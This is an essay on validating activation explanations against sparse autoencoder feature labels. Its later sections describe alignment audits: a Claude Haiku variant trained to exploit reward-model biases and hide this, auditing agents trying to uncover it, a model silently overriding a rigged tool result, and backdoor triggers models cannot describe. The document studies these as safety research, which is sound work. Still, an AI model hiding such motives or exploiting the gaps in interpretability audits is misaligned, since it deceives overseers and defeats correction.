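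Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, succeeded for 16 to 38 percent of the sentences, depending on the model and layer. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in all six settings, succeeding for 19 to 56 percent. The researchers' own system, which trains a labeling model using the feature's response as feedback, reached 27 to 58 percent. Much better labels are therefore possible for the same features, and a researcher can improve an SAE comparison by replacing the default ones.

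In two of the cases, a plausible label failed completely. Neuronpedia described one feature of Gemma 2 9B as responding to coding syntax and web development. A sentence about buttons in an HTML template fitted this description well but produced a strength of 0. The feature actually responds to the Dart programming language, and a sentence with Dart terms produced a strength of 136, well above the recorded maximum of 81. GPT-5 labeled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as detecting "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". That feature actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and a sentence full of ordinary verbs ending in -s also produced a strength of 0.

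He and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the advantages of their system, so they are not typical. A failure in the main test also doesn't always mean that the feature stayed inactive, because a sentence that raises it to 40 percent of its maximum still counts as a failure. The problem looks less severe in a test with people. Three annotators read a label and two similar texts, and tried to pick the one text that strongly activated the feature. With the default labels, they were right for 31 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing and almost 44 with the new system's labels.

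Broad labels also make different features look alike. He and colleagues studied 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B and took the 10 percent of feature pairs with the least similar directions. If directions and labels were unrelated, 10 percent of these pairs would also be in the top tenth for label similarity. The share was 15.9 percent with the default labels and 3.7 percent with the new system's labels. A judge that receives "technical terms related to web development" and "technical terms related to databases" for two very different features is unlikely to be able to tell which one supports a claim about software.

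When a feature doesn't fire on a text that fits its label, the label may be wrong, or the feature itself may be unreliable. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a feature fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires at all.

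Most features did well, with average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. But some features had low sensitivity even though people and models find their examples easy to understand. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, since human raters called 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent for a control group of texts on which the feature did fire.

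Those 82 features are about 6 percent of the interpretable ones, a small problem compared with the errors in labels. The true share may be higher because the researchers had to exclude rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 79 percent of the sample for the million-feature SAEs. One known cause of the problem is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the texts that both should cover. The absence of a deception feature is therefore only weak evidence against a claim about deception.

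In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues also added automatic labels to the prompt, which already contained good examples. The texts the model then wrote activated the features less often than those it wrote without labels. The researchers attributed this to labels that were too general.

### When experts write the labels

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether human experts could write better labels than the automatic ones. They started with the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, had produced for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of these labels inadequate. Only 2 were factually wrong, while 7 were too broad or too narrow, 3 were unclear or too long, and 7 described the input when the feature was about the model's next word.

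Some features affect what a model writes but have no simple pattern in the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words to do with reputation. The standard pipeline looks for patterns in the text around a feature's activations, so it often misdescribes such features. They matter most for text explanations because they could confirm a claim about what the model is going to write, such as a claim that it plans to use "rabbit" as a rhyme.

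Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three sources of labels on 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set after trying out prompts and strengthening or weakening the features to see what changed. An automated agent with similar tools wrote another, and Delphi supplied the third. The post's summary gives the scores as 58 percent for the humans, 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi, but this compares the humans' detection score with the other two methods' averages over three tests. The gap is smaller when all three averages are compared:

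| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The embedding test uses a small model to measure whether a label resembles texts that activate the feature more than it resembles other texts. The humans were only slightly behind on this test, but they were far behind on the two tests in which a language model has to apply the label.

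Parkhamchuk and Payne take the result as weak evidence that the features limit the scores. On this view, many features have no clean meaning, so no single sentence can predict them well and better methods don't help. Consistent with this, the best score from any of the three sources averaged 92 percent for features that fire mostly on one token and 77 percent for features whose activations are spread over many tokens, although each group had only five features.

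The scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have had trouble applying labels with several conditions, which would explain the paper's examples at least as well. One feature fires on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". A human label that described all three scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5 percent. Both labels describe the same feature, so the feature can't explain the human label's lower score. Another human label scored about 30 percent, well below chance, even though it had proved accurate when people tested it by hand. As the researchers adjusted the agent's instructions to raise the scores, its labels became more and more like Delphi's.

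The same bias could affect SAE support, because a language model also applies the labels there. Replacing short automatic labels with careful expert ones might lower the score of a correct explanation, unless the researcher first checks that the judge can apply the expert labels correctly.

### The highest score a perfect explanation can get

Label errors and judge errors together put a ceiling on SAE support. Suppose every claim in an explanation is true and corresponds to exactly one feature on the list. The claim gets its match only if the feature's label is right and the judge recognizes the match. If labels are right 80 percent of the time, the judge is right 90 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the expected support is

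$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

An auditor who did not know about the ceiling would suspect more than a quarter of the claims in a flawless explanation.

The ceiling of 0.72 does not depend much on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent of errors in the labels. It rises to 0.80 if the judge fails only on wrong labels, and falls to 0.70 if the judge fails only on correct ones. Features that don't activate when they should lower the ceiling further. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of about 0.86 for million-feature SAEs, which would reduce it from 0.72 to 0.62. A claim that corresponds to two or three features has several chances of a match, which raises the ceiling.

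The calculation also assumes that there are no lucky matches, although broad labels make them likely. Suppose a quarter of all claims that would otherwise go unmatched, true or false, find some label that the judge accepts. True claims then get a match with probability $0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.25 = 0.79$, and false claims with probability 0.25. If a share $p$ of the claims is true, the expected support is

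$$0.79p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.54p$$

With lucky matches, a perfect explanation scores 0.79 and a completely false one scores 0.25. A score of 0.72 would indicate a perfect explanation if there were no lucky matches, but with them it means that about 13 percent of the claims are false. Interpreting an explainer's score therefore requires measuring how often lucky matches occur. The control with features from the wrong token gives a rough estimate.

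The 80 percent figure is an illustration, and the real one depends on what counts as a correct label. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, 48 of 50 labels were not factually wrong, which would give a ceiling of 0.86 with the same judge. Only 31 met all of the study's criteria, which would give 0.56. The ceiling will be closer to 0.86 if the judge needs only the general topic, and closer to 0.56 if it has to confirm a specific claim.

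### Comparing claims with texts

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose argue for measuring how interpretable features are without using labels. A poor label score could come from the feature, the model that wrote the label, the prompt that model received or the model that applied the label, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. Paulo and Belrose also reject the assumption that a feature is understandable only if its meaning fits into a short phrase. They consider it enough that a person who has seen some examples can tell which new texts will activate the feature.

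Their test measures this directly by giving an evaluator five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and asking which one does not. The two researchers took the test themselves for 56 features of a small model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the four activating texts came from the top of the feature's activation range. For one feature in seven, they were right less than 30 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.85), so a language model can do the test on a large scale.

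An SAE comparison could use the intruder test to drop features that nobody can interpret, whatever their labels. It could also replace each feature's label with a few example texts for the judge to read. Five 32-token excerpts for each of ten features total only 1,600 tokens. In each trial, Paulo and Belrose take all the activating texts from the same tenth of the feature's range, and a researcher could likewise choose excerpts in which the feature is about as strong as it is in the activation being tested. A weakly active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature would then come with texts that mostly have nothing to do with the bridge, so the judge would have no reason to accept a claim about San Francisco.

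This would still leave the judge to guess each feature's meaning from a few excerpts, as the labeling model does, and the judge could just as easily settle on "web development" for the Dart feature. The researcher would also lose the chance to inspect and correct the labels, unless the judge had to write down what it took each feature to mean.

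## Feature labels as an answer key for explainers

An explainer can take a single SAE direction as input instead of a whole activation. The direction already has a label, so a researcher can ask the explainer what the direction means and compare the answer with the label. This avoids having to split an explanation into claims and match them with a list of features. One dictionary supplies tens of thousands of labeled directions, enough to train an explainer as well as grade it. But this method assumes the labels are correct, and many are wrong or too broad.

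### Learning to reproduce labels

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* contains the fullest test of the method. It examines whether a language model can learn to describe its own internals, and whether it describes them better than other models can. The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer. They took the feature labels from Neuronpedia and call them ground truth.

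The explainer is a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B. It receives a question about what a vector means at some layer, with the SAE direction in place of a word, and is trained to answer with the feature's label. It never receives the texts that activate the feature. For testing, the researchers held back 1,550 features, 50 from each of 31 layers. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's similarity to the label from 0 to 1. A simulation test, which does not use the label, measured how well the answer predicts where in a text the direction is strong.

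The researchers compared the explainer with two simpler methods. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature with the most similar direction and copies its label. SelfIE, which needs no training, prompts an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to define the vector. SelfIE is sensitive to the length of the inserted vector, so the researchers tried five lengths and counted only the best answer. All scores in the table are out of 100, and the simulation scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

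| Source of the description | Agreement with the label | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| SelfIE | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 |

The explainer beat the copied labels by almost 18 points on features outside its training data, so it learned something general about directions. But copying alone scored 58.5, so a method can score about that high on agreement just by looking up similar features and reusing their labels. SelfIE's definitions resemble the labels much less than copied labels do, yet they predict the direction's strength slightly better. Agreement therefore depends partly on knowing what Neuronpedia labels usually look like.

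The paper reports 81.25 percent agreement between the judge and a human annotator, a figure that includes partial credit for near misses. The annotator looked at 100 pairs of answers, each with its label, and decided which answer was better or that they were equally good. The judge's ratings implied the same choice in 64 cases and the opposite preference in only 3. This supports the judge's ranking of answers but not the absolute score of 76.2, because the annotator gave no absolute ratings. The score also varies between models. When the researchers repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, the best explainer scored 57.1, compared with about 33 for copying.

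### Scoring higher than the answer key

An explainer that reproduced every label exactly would score 43.3 on simulation, the same as the labels. The trained explainer scored 45.1, so its lead must come from answers that differ from the labels. The researchers call the lead significant and attribute it to noise in the labels.

An explainer trained on noisy labels can become more accurate than the labels if their errors are irregular. Suppose 20 features with similar directions all respond to ferries, but only 16 are labeled as such and the other 4 have unrelated labels. Unless the explainer memorizes the four exceptions, it will answer "ferries" for all 20 and for any new feature with a similar direction. If the errors are regular, the explainer will learn them. For example, if the labeling model routinely wrote "transport" for ferry features, the explainer would learn to write "transport"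 too, and its answers would be marked correct because they match the labels.

Agreement with the labels is no longer a good measure of progress once an explainer can be more accurate than they are. Suppose the labels are right for 70 of 100 features. An explainer that copies every label matches 100 percent of them but is right for only 70 features. Another explainer is right for 65 of the 70 correctly labeled features and 25 of the 30 mislabeled ones. It is right for 90 features but matches only 65 percent of the labels.

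To see how often this happens, the researchers examined 100 of the explainer's answers that the judge had scored 0. They attributed about 44 percent of these scores to the label, 11 percent to the judge, 18 percent to features that fire too rarely to characterize well, and about 27 percent to ordinary mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly answered "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts" and received a 0.

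This check can only raise the explainer's measured accuracy, because the researchers did not examine a matching sample of high-scoring answers, where the explainer may have reproduced a wrong label. A fair estimate would need both samples, with the labels and answers in random order so that the annotator could not tell which was which.

The simulation score is also not fully independent of the labels, because the researchers trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels. The simulator learned what a phrase in that style usually implies about a text, and the explainer learned to write such phrases. The shared style can't by itself explain the explainer's 1.8-point lead over the labels, since the labels have the same style. However, trained models tend towards typical wording, and the simulator may handle typical phrases better than unusual ones, so part of the lead could reflect wording rather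 than accuracy. The test isn't circular, because the strengths that the simulator has to predict come from Llama's own activations. But those strengths are dot products between the direction and the activation, while the labels describe texts on which the SAE's encoder fires, which may put the labels at a slight disadvantage.

Another experiment found a similar lead with a different measure. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter that prepares the SAE direction for it:

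$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $h$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is a single learned number and $b$ is a learned vector. For Llama-3.1-8B this makes 4,097 learned numbers, far too few to store tens of thousands of labels. The vector $b$ is the same for every feature, yet it accounted for about 85 percent of the reduction in training loss. The adapter therefore seems to have learned from the labels mainly how to present a vector so that the model answers in the form of a label. The meaning of a particular feature had to come from its direction and from what the model had already learned, which helps explain how the answers could be better than the labels. An adapter with 16.8 million learned numbers fitted its training labels much more closely but did hardly any better on new features.

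Pepper and colleagues mainly measured how often a feature activates on texts written to fit its description. On Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter's descriptions scored 70 percent and the labels 50 percent. But the method produces six descriptions of each feature and uses a separate scoring run to choose among them, which gives it an advantage over a single label. On an 8B model, the adapter scored 59.2 percent and the labels 50.8 percent. Choosing among five paraphrases of each label raised the labels' score to 56.1 percent, so more than half of the adapter's lead came from having several wordings.

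On detection, the best adapter tied the labels at 0.722. Pepper and colleagues point out that a broad description can match many activating texts but be a poor guide for writing new ones, while a precise description can do the reverse. An explainer can therefore beat its labels on one outside measure without being better in general.

He and colleagues used the labels only for the first stage of training. Their explainer first learned to reproduce Neuronpedia labels and then wrote several descriptions of each new feature. Another language model wrote texts to fit each description, and the researchers ranked the descriptions by the strongest response that any of these texts produced. Two rounds of training then made the explainer more likely to produce the higher-ranked descriptions. In the same comparison, an activation oracle trained without this feedback scored below the default labels in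 all six settings on the share of texts that activate the feature, so a trained explainer does not always beat those labels. The ranking uses only the strongest response and does not mark a description down for missing other texts on which the feature fires, so it may favour descriptions that are too narrow.

### Keeping only the well-labeled features

Researchers can also filter out poor labels before using the rest as an answer key. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues labeled the first 20,000 features from each of three SAEs for Qwen3-8B, using an automated pipeline that relied on GPT-5 mini. They kept only the features whose labels scored above 80 percent on detection, which left about 15,000 per SAE. This cost roughly $1,000.

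They then wrote four yes/no questions for each label. For a feature labeled as responding to sports stadiums, one question might be whether it is related to stadiums, and another whether it is related to libraries. This gave about 180,000 questions for training an activation oracle. The oracle also learned to predict the five texts that activate a feature most strongly, a task that needs no labels. It became much better at describing SAE features, but no better than GPT-5 mini, which was given the activating texts. If the researchers compared the two on the features they had kept, the comparison favored GPT-5 mini, because the filter had removed every feature on which GPT-5 mini's label did badly.

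Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, first checked how many labels were usable. They read the texts that most strongly activated 200 random features from a 262,000-feature SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. They could find no coherent pattern for 155 of the features, and Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. Only 11.5 percent of the sample had both a recognizable pattern and an accurate label, whereas 75 percent of Karvonen and colleagues' features passed their filter. The two studies used different SAEs and labels, but they also used different standards, since a label that is too broad can still pass a detection test.

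Meng and colleagues therefore filtered the labels with a language model, Qwen3-30B. The model received each label with up to 12 activating texts, with the most strongly activating token marked in each text. It rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens were and how specific the label was, and judged whether the label fitted each text. A stricter second round used up to eight texts. To qualify for training, a label needed at least 4 on both ratings and had to fit at least 87.5 percent of the texts. A "gold" label needed 5 on both ratings. The researchers read 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound.

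They used up to 48,000 of these pairs to train a copy of Gemma-3-27B, which they call a verbalizer. The SAE direction enters at the SAE's own layer, where a fixed operation adds it to the activations of the last four tokens of the prompt, and training changes only the later layers. Qwen3-30B then decided whether each new description agreed with the label. The best verbalizer, for layer 16, had the following agreement on three sets of features, and on corresponding sets from a smaller SAE that it had not trained on:

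| Test set | SAE used in training | Unseen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features, training standard | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| 1,000 features, gold standard | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| 200 gold features from the start of the dictionary | 80.5% | 56.5% |

Features at the start of the dictionary differ from the rest because these SAEs prioritize them when reconstructing activations. Raising the label standard from training to gold increased agreement by only 4 points, while choosing gold features from the start of the dictionary increased it by another 24. On the unseen SAE, the order is reversed, and features from the start score lowest. A score such as 80.5 percent therefore depends heavily on which features are tested. The layer also matters, since the verbalizer for layer 53 reached only about 25 percent on the larger gold set.

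The judge was also lenient. Its instructions were to count two descriptions as agreeing if one is a subset of the other or if they have a strong logical or contextual association, so "music" and "jazz concerts" would get full credit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement measures consistency with the filtered labels, not whether a description is correct.

Discarding badly labeled features makes the test fairer because a bad label can no longer make a right answer count as wrong. It also makes the test easier because it removes features with no recognizable pattern, which are hard to describe. The scores do not show how much each effect contributes. The right answer for a feature with no pattern would be that it has no clear meaning, but the verbalizer was trained only on features with a clear meaning. Meng and colleagues report agreement only for features that passed the filter,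 so it is unknown how often the verbalizer produces a made-up meaning for the others.

This matters for checking text explanations because the features active on a token have not been filtered for clear patterns or accurate labels. If 11.5 percent were typical, a list of the ten strongest features would contain about one with both. The number may be higher, since features that are often among the strongest may be easier to interpret than a random sample from the dictionary. A researcher could check this by running the same audit on features from actual lists.

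### When the activating texts favour the verbalizer

Even among well-labeled features, the label is not always the better description. Meng and colleagues compared some of the disagreements with the texts that activate the feature most strongly:

| Neuronpedia label | Verbalizer | Token with the strongest activation |
|---|---|---|
| "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "forever" | "forever" |
| "describing bad or unpleasant things" | "nasty" | "nasty" |
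| "introduces contingencies" | "sometimes" | "sometimes" |
| "energetic social activities and atmospheres" | "lively atmosphere" | "lively" |

In each case the labeling model turned a single word into a general concept. A judge that used the second label to check a text explanation could accept a claim about bad weather because of a feature that responds to the word "nasty". The verbalizer's shorter description would make this mistake less likely. But the lenient judge would probably count "forever" as agreeing with a label about eternal states, since the word is a special case of that concept. The agreement score would then be the same whether the verbalizer improved on the label or repeated it.

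The examples were selected, so they do not show how often the verbalizer is better. The verbalizer isn't exactly right about the last example either, because "lively" also activates the feature in texts about debates and music. The evidence also comes only from strong activations, so the broader label may still fit a feature's whole range of activations better.

### From single directions to whole activations

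Auditors usually want an explanation of a whole activation, which combines many directions and has no label. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether an explainer trained only on SAE directions could provide one. The paper gave the explainer activations from ordinary web text and scored its descriptions by simulation alone. The score measures how well a description predicts the dot products between its activation and the activations on other tokens. A high score means that the description helps identify where the model has similar activations, but some of its claims may still be false.

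| Source of the description | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| SelfIE | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The two columns involve different kinds of vectors, so the rise from 45.1 to 49.7 does not mean the explainer is better at whole activations. The order of the methods is more informative. Llama-3.1-70B matched the smaller Llama on SAE features but fell 16 points behind it on whole activations, below SelfIE, which had no training. Qwen3-8B was only a few points behind on features but scored less than half as much on whole activations. These two models need a learned linear map to convert the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B into their own format. When the researchers started with an untrained map for the 70B model, its score on whole activations fell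 to 12.6, while its score on features fell only to 39.5. An explainer can therefore do well on SAE features and still fail on whole activations, which are what an auditor cares about, at least when it is not a copy of the model it describes.

It is unclear how much the labels helped the explainer that is a copy. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8 percent of the total, it scored about 44 on whole activations, which is 89 percent of its final score. SelfIE scored 43.3 with the same model and no labels, though it used the best of five attempts. The model seems to have had most of its ability to describe whole activations before training, and the remaining 99 percent of the labels added about 5 points.

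Pepper and colleagues tested whether adapters trained on SAE feature labels could also describe topic vectors. They made these vectors by running Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by one of nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and subtracting the average activation from each result. They counted a description as correct if its closest match among all the topics was the right one. The simple adapter, trained on Llama Scope labels, was correct for 8.7 percent of topics, compared with 1.3 percent without training and 79.4 percent when trained on topic vectors instead. A more flexible adapter trained on the Llama Scope labels fitted SAE features more closely and equalled the labels on detection, but it was correct for only 0.8 percent of topics.

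Training on feature labels does transfer to ordinary activations to some extent. Pepper and colleagues also used questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a country to name its currency. They report that their adapters could recover intermediate answers that appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. Karvonen and colleagues found less benefit. Adding the SAE tasks to their oracle's training gave modest gains on some classification tests, but little or no improvement on the auditing tests, and sometimes slightly worse results. They left the SAE tasks out of the final oracle.

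An explainer of whole activations must also describe several features at once. Meng and colleagues tested the simplest case, giving their verbalizer two directions together, each at half the usual strength. The directions for "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes" produced "deadlines and exhaustion". Those for "firmware updates and security" and "version numbers" produced "software version numbers", which leaves out security. The researchers report only selected examples, with no overall score. A real activation may combine dozens of features, but the verbalizer can write at most 15 tokens.

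The verbalizer can also add information when features are combined. Given the sum of the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", it produced "love of coffee". The sum does not specify how the two concepts are related, so although this reading is natural, the same sum could come from a text about a couple who meet in a café. A judge comparing "love of coffee" with the two labels would find a match for each word, but no evidence that anyone in the text loves coffee.

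## Why a sound explanation and a sound feature list can disagree

A text explanation and a list of SAE features can disagree even if every label is accurate, the judge makes no mistakes, and both tools work as intended. The explanation can contain anything English can express, while the feature list is drawn from a fixed set. Better labels and stricter judging would remove some mismatches, but not those caused by this difference.

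### Claims finer than any feature

In one case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the two methods supported the same account, but the text explanation made a claim too specific for any feature to confirm.

In automated tests, the model had sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one transcript in which a user asks the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its system prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also instructed the model to report results accurately.

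The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later attended to this stored answer instead of the tool's result. They referred to deception and an incorrect answer only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. When the model produced its final answer, it attended to both numbers, but more strongly to the one it had computed itself.

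A strict judge could still find mismatches here. A feature for "ends in 91" fits 391 and 591 as well as 491, so it confirms only the last two digits of the claimed answer. The claim that the model relied on its stored answer is about how one token influenced another, which a list of features active on a single token could not confirm. The graph could test this claim because it estimates influence, and it shows that the claim is slightly off, since the model also used the tool's result. The published description of the graph mentions no feature for deception, so only the NLA provides evidence for that part of the account.

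### Claims that combine several features

An explanation can also combine concepts that the dictionary represents separately, such as "love" and "coffee" in "love of coffee". An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA explanations suggested that the model suspected its user of being a native Russian speaker. If the active features were labeled "Russian language" and "mistakes by English learners", they would fit that explanation but wouldn't confirm that the model had connected either concept with the user.

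*Data centric interpretability for LLM based multi agent* found a similar difference on a larger scale. It compared SAE features with summaries written by a language model as ways to follow changes in AI agents' behaviour as they learned the strategy game Diplomacy. The features revealed fine-grained patterns such as role-playing and language switching, while the summaries captured strategic behaviour and bugs in the game environment. The researchers also had to group features before they could turn them into readable hypotheses about training. The summaries described game transcripts and not activations, but a text explanation of activations can also combine many details into one statement.

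### Information that no single direction holds

An SAE feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. Some information doesn't fit this form. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 if Anna supports a proposal and −1 if she opposes it, and another entry does the same for Ben. They agree if the entries are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A feature with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and offset $b$ fires in both cases only if

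$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$$

Adding the two conditions gives $b > 0$. The feature must also stay inactive when Anna and Ben disagree:

$$w_1 - w_2 + b \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

Adding these gives $b \le 0$, which contradicts the first result. So no single feature can mean "Anna and Ben agree". A dictionary could have separate features for joint support and joint opposition, or one feature for each person's view. In the second case, a true claim that they agree would not match any label.

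An explainer is a whole language model, so it could work out from the two entries whether Anna and Ben agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be able to read information stored nonlinearly in this way, but they give no example. The same ability lets a verbalizer invent content, and invented content is hard to tell from content it has read from the activation. In the example, the activation does at least determine whether Anna and Ben agree, although the model under study may never use that fact.

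If the explainer draws on general knowledge, it can add claims that have no basis in the activation. Suppose an activation encodes only that a ferry stayed in port, and the explanation adds that there was a storm. The addition may be true of the text, since storms often keep ferries in port, but the activation doesn't encode it. A comparison with SAE features should catch this kind of error, but the score doesn't distinguish it from a claim that is merely too fine-grained or too complex for the dictionary.

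### Features that the explanation leaves out

The feature list will also inevitably include active features that the explanation doesn't mention, because the verbalizer can write only about 500 tokens. If 250 features are active, that leaves two tokens for each, and some tokens go to repetition and quotations from the text.

The training reward determines which omissions are cheap. Suppose an explanation would allow a perfect reconstruction except that it leaves out one feature, which is at right angles to everything else in the activation and makes up a share $s$ of its squared length. The cosine between the activation and its reconstruction is then $\sqrt{1-s}$, and the reward is

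$$r = -2\,(1 - \sqrt{1-s})$$

Leaving out a feature that makes up a quarter of an activation's squared length raises the training loss by about 0.27, compared with 0.01 for a feature that makes up a hundredth. Training therefore does little to make the verbalizer mention small features, even though a small feature for deception could matter more to an auditor than a large one for the text's genre.

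The explainer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model, which behaves differently when a particular trigger appears in the input. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it, and an NLA built from the model might be unable to describe it either. They call this concern speculative and say it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far.

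### A hidden motive without a feature

For an auditor, the most serious gap is a concept missing entirely from the dictionary. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out that language models learn so many concepts that an SAE must be very large to recover all the relevant ones. Even a large dictionary can lack a concept that was rare in the SAE's training data, because a direction that is rarely needed does little to reduce the average loss.

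Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared an SAE and an NLA on a model whose hidden motive they knew, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing game. In such a game, researchers give a model a secret flaw and auditors try to find it. The flaw here involves the reward model, a second AI that scores a chatbot's responses during training as a human might. The variant was trained on synthetic documents about an invented paper, attributed to Oxford researchers, that lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. In Anthropic's example, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

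To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit errors in reward models. Noticing the chocolate is not enough.

Bricken and colleagues had already tried this game with AI agents as auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). They report that a single agent with conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13 percent of the time, and that pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42 percent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the planted documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating documents. An auditor of a real model would not know which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

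For the new comparison, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic data, without the planted documents. Both used activations from the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor because it lacked information about the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the resulting grades matched their own on 22 reports.

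Anthropic gives success rates for agents that could not search the altered model's training data. For the other conditions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the results in words:

| Training data the agent could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools | 12–15% |
| All stages of training | Lower than with the NLA | Higher than without it |
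| First stage only, including the planted documents | Search alone did well | No benefit |

The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any of the three conditions. The NLA reliably raised it in two, although agents without training data still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The NLA gave no benefit when the agent could search only the first stage, because a search for "reward model" found the planted documents almost immediately. The success rates are not directly comparable with those of Bricken and colleagues, who used a different auditor and set-up. The new rubric also gave more credit than the old one for evidence from model internals.

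The agents' reports help explain the difference between the tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. These explanations appeared most often at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. In a separate test with nine prompts, some explanations named the Oxford study, including on general prompts.

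Suppose one of these explanations claims that the recipe includes chocolate and that including it exploits a known reward-model bias. With this SAE, only the first claim would match a feature, so support would be 0.5. An auditor who discarded unsupported claims would lose the claim that identifies the motive and so wins the game, leaving only what is obvious from the recipe. The researchers did not calculate SAE support in this audit, but they knew the second claim was true of the model because they had implanted the motive themselves.

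We can be less sure that the explanation was also true of the activation. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the planted documents. An activation might encode only the chocolate, and the verbalizer might add the link to reward models from information in its own weights.

Results from another layer make it less likely that the verbalizer added the link to reward models from memory. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases, but their explanations did not contain reward-model terms. A verbalizer that started from the same weights should have been able to add the link there too. Earlier research also found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the model but not at later layers. Since a linear feature for the concept can exist at the SAE's layer, nonlinear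 storage is an unlikely reason for the SAE's failure. It is more likely that the generic data contained too few examples for the SAE to learn the feature.

### Tools that read different places

The tools can also disagree because they are applied to different layers. In the audit's altered model, an NLA near the middle and a perfect SAE two-thirds of the way through would disagree about reward models, although each would be accurate for its own layer.

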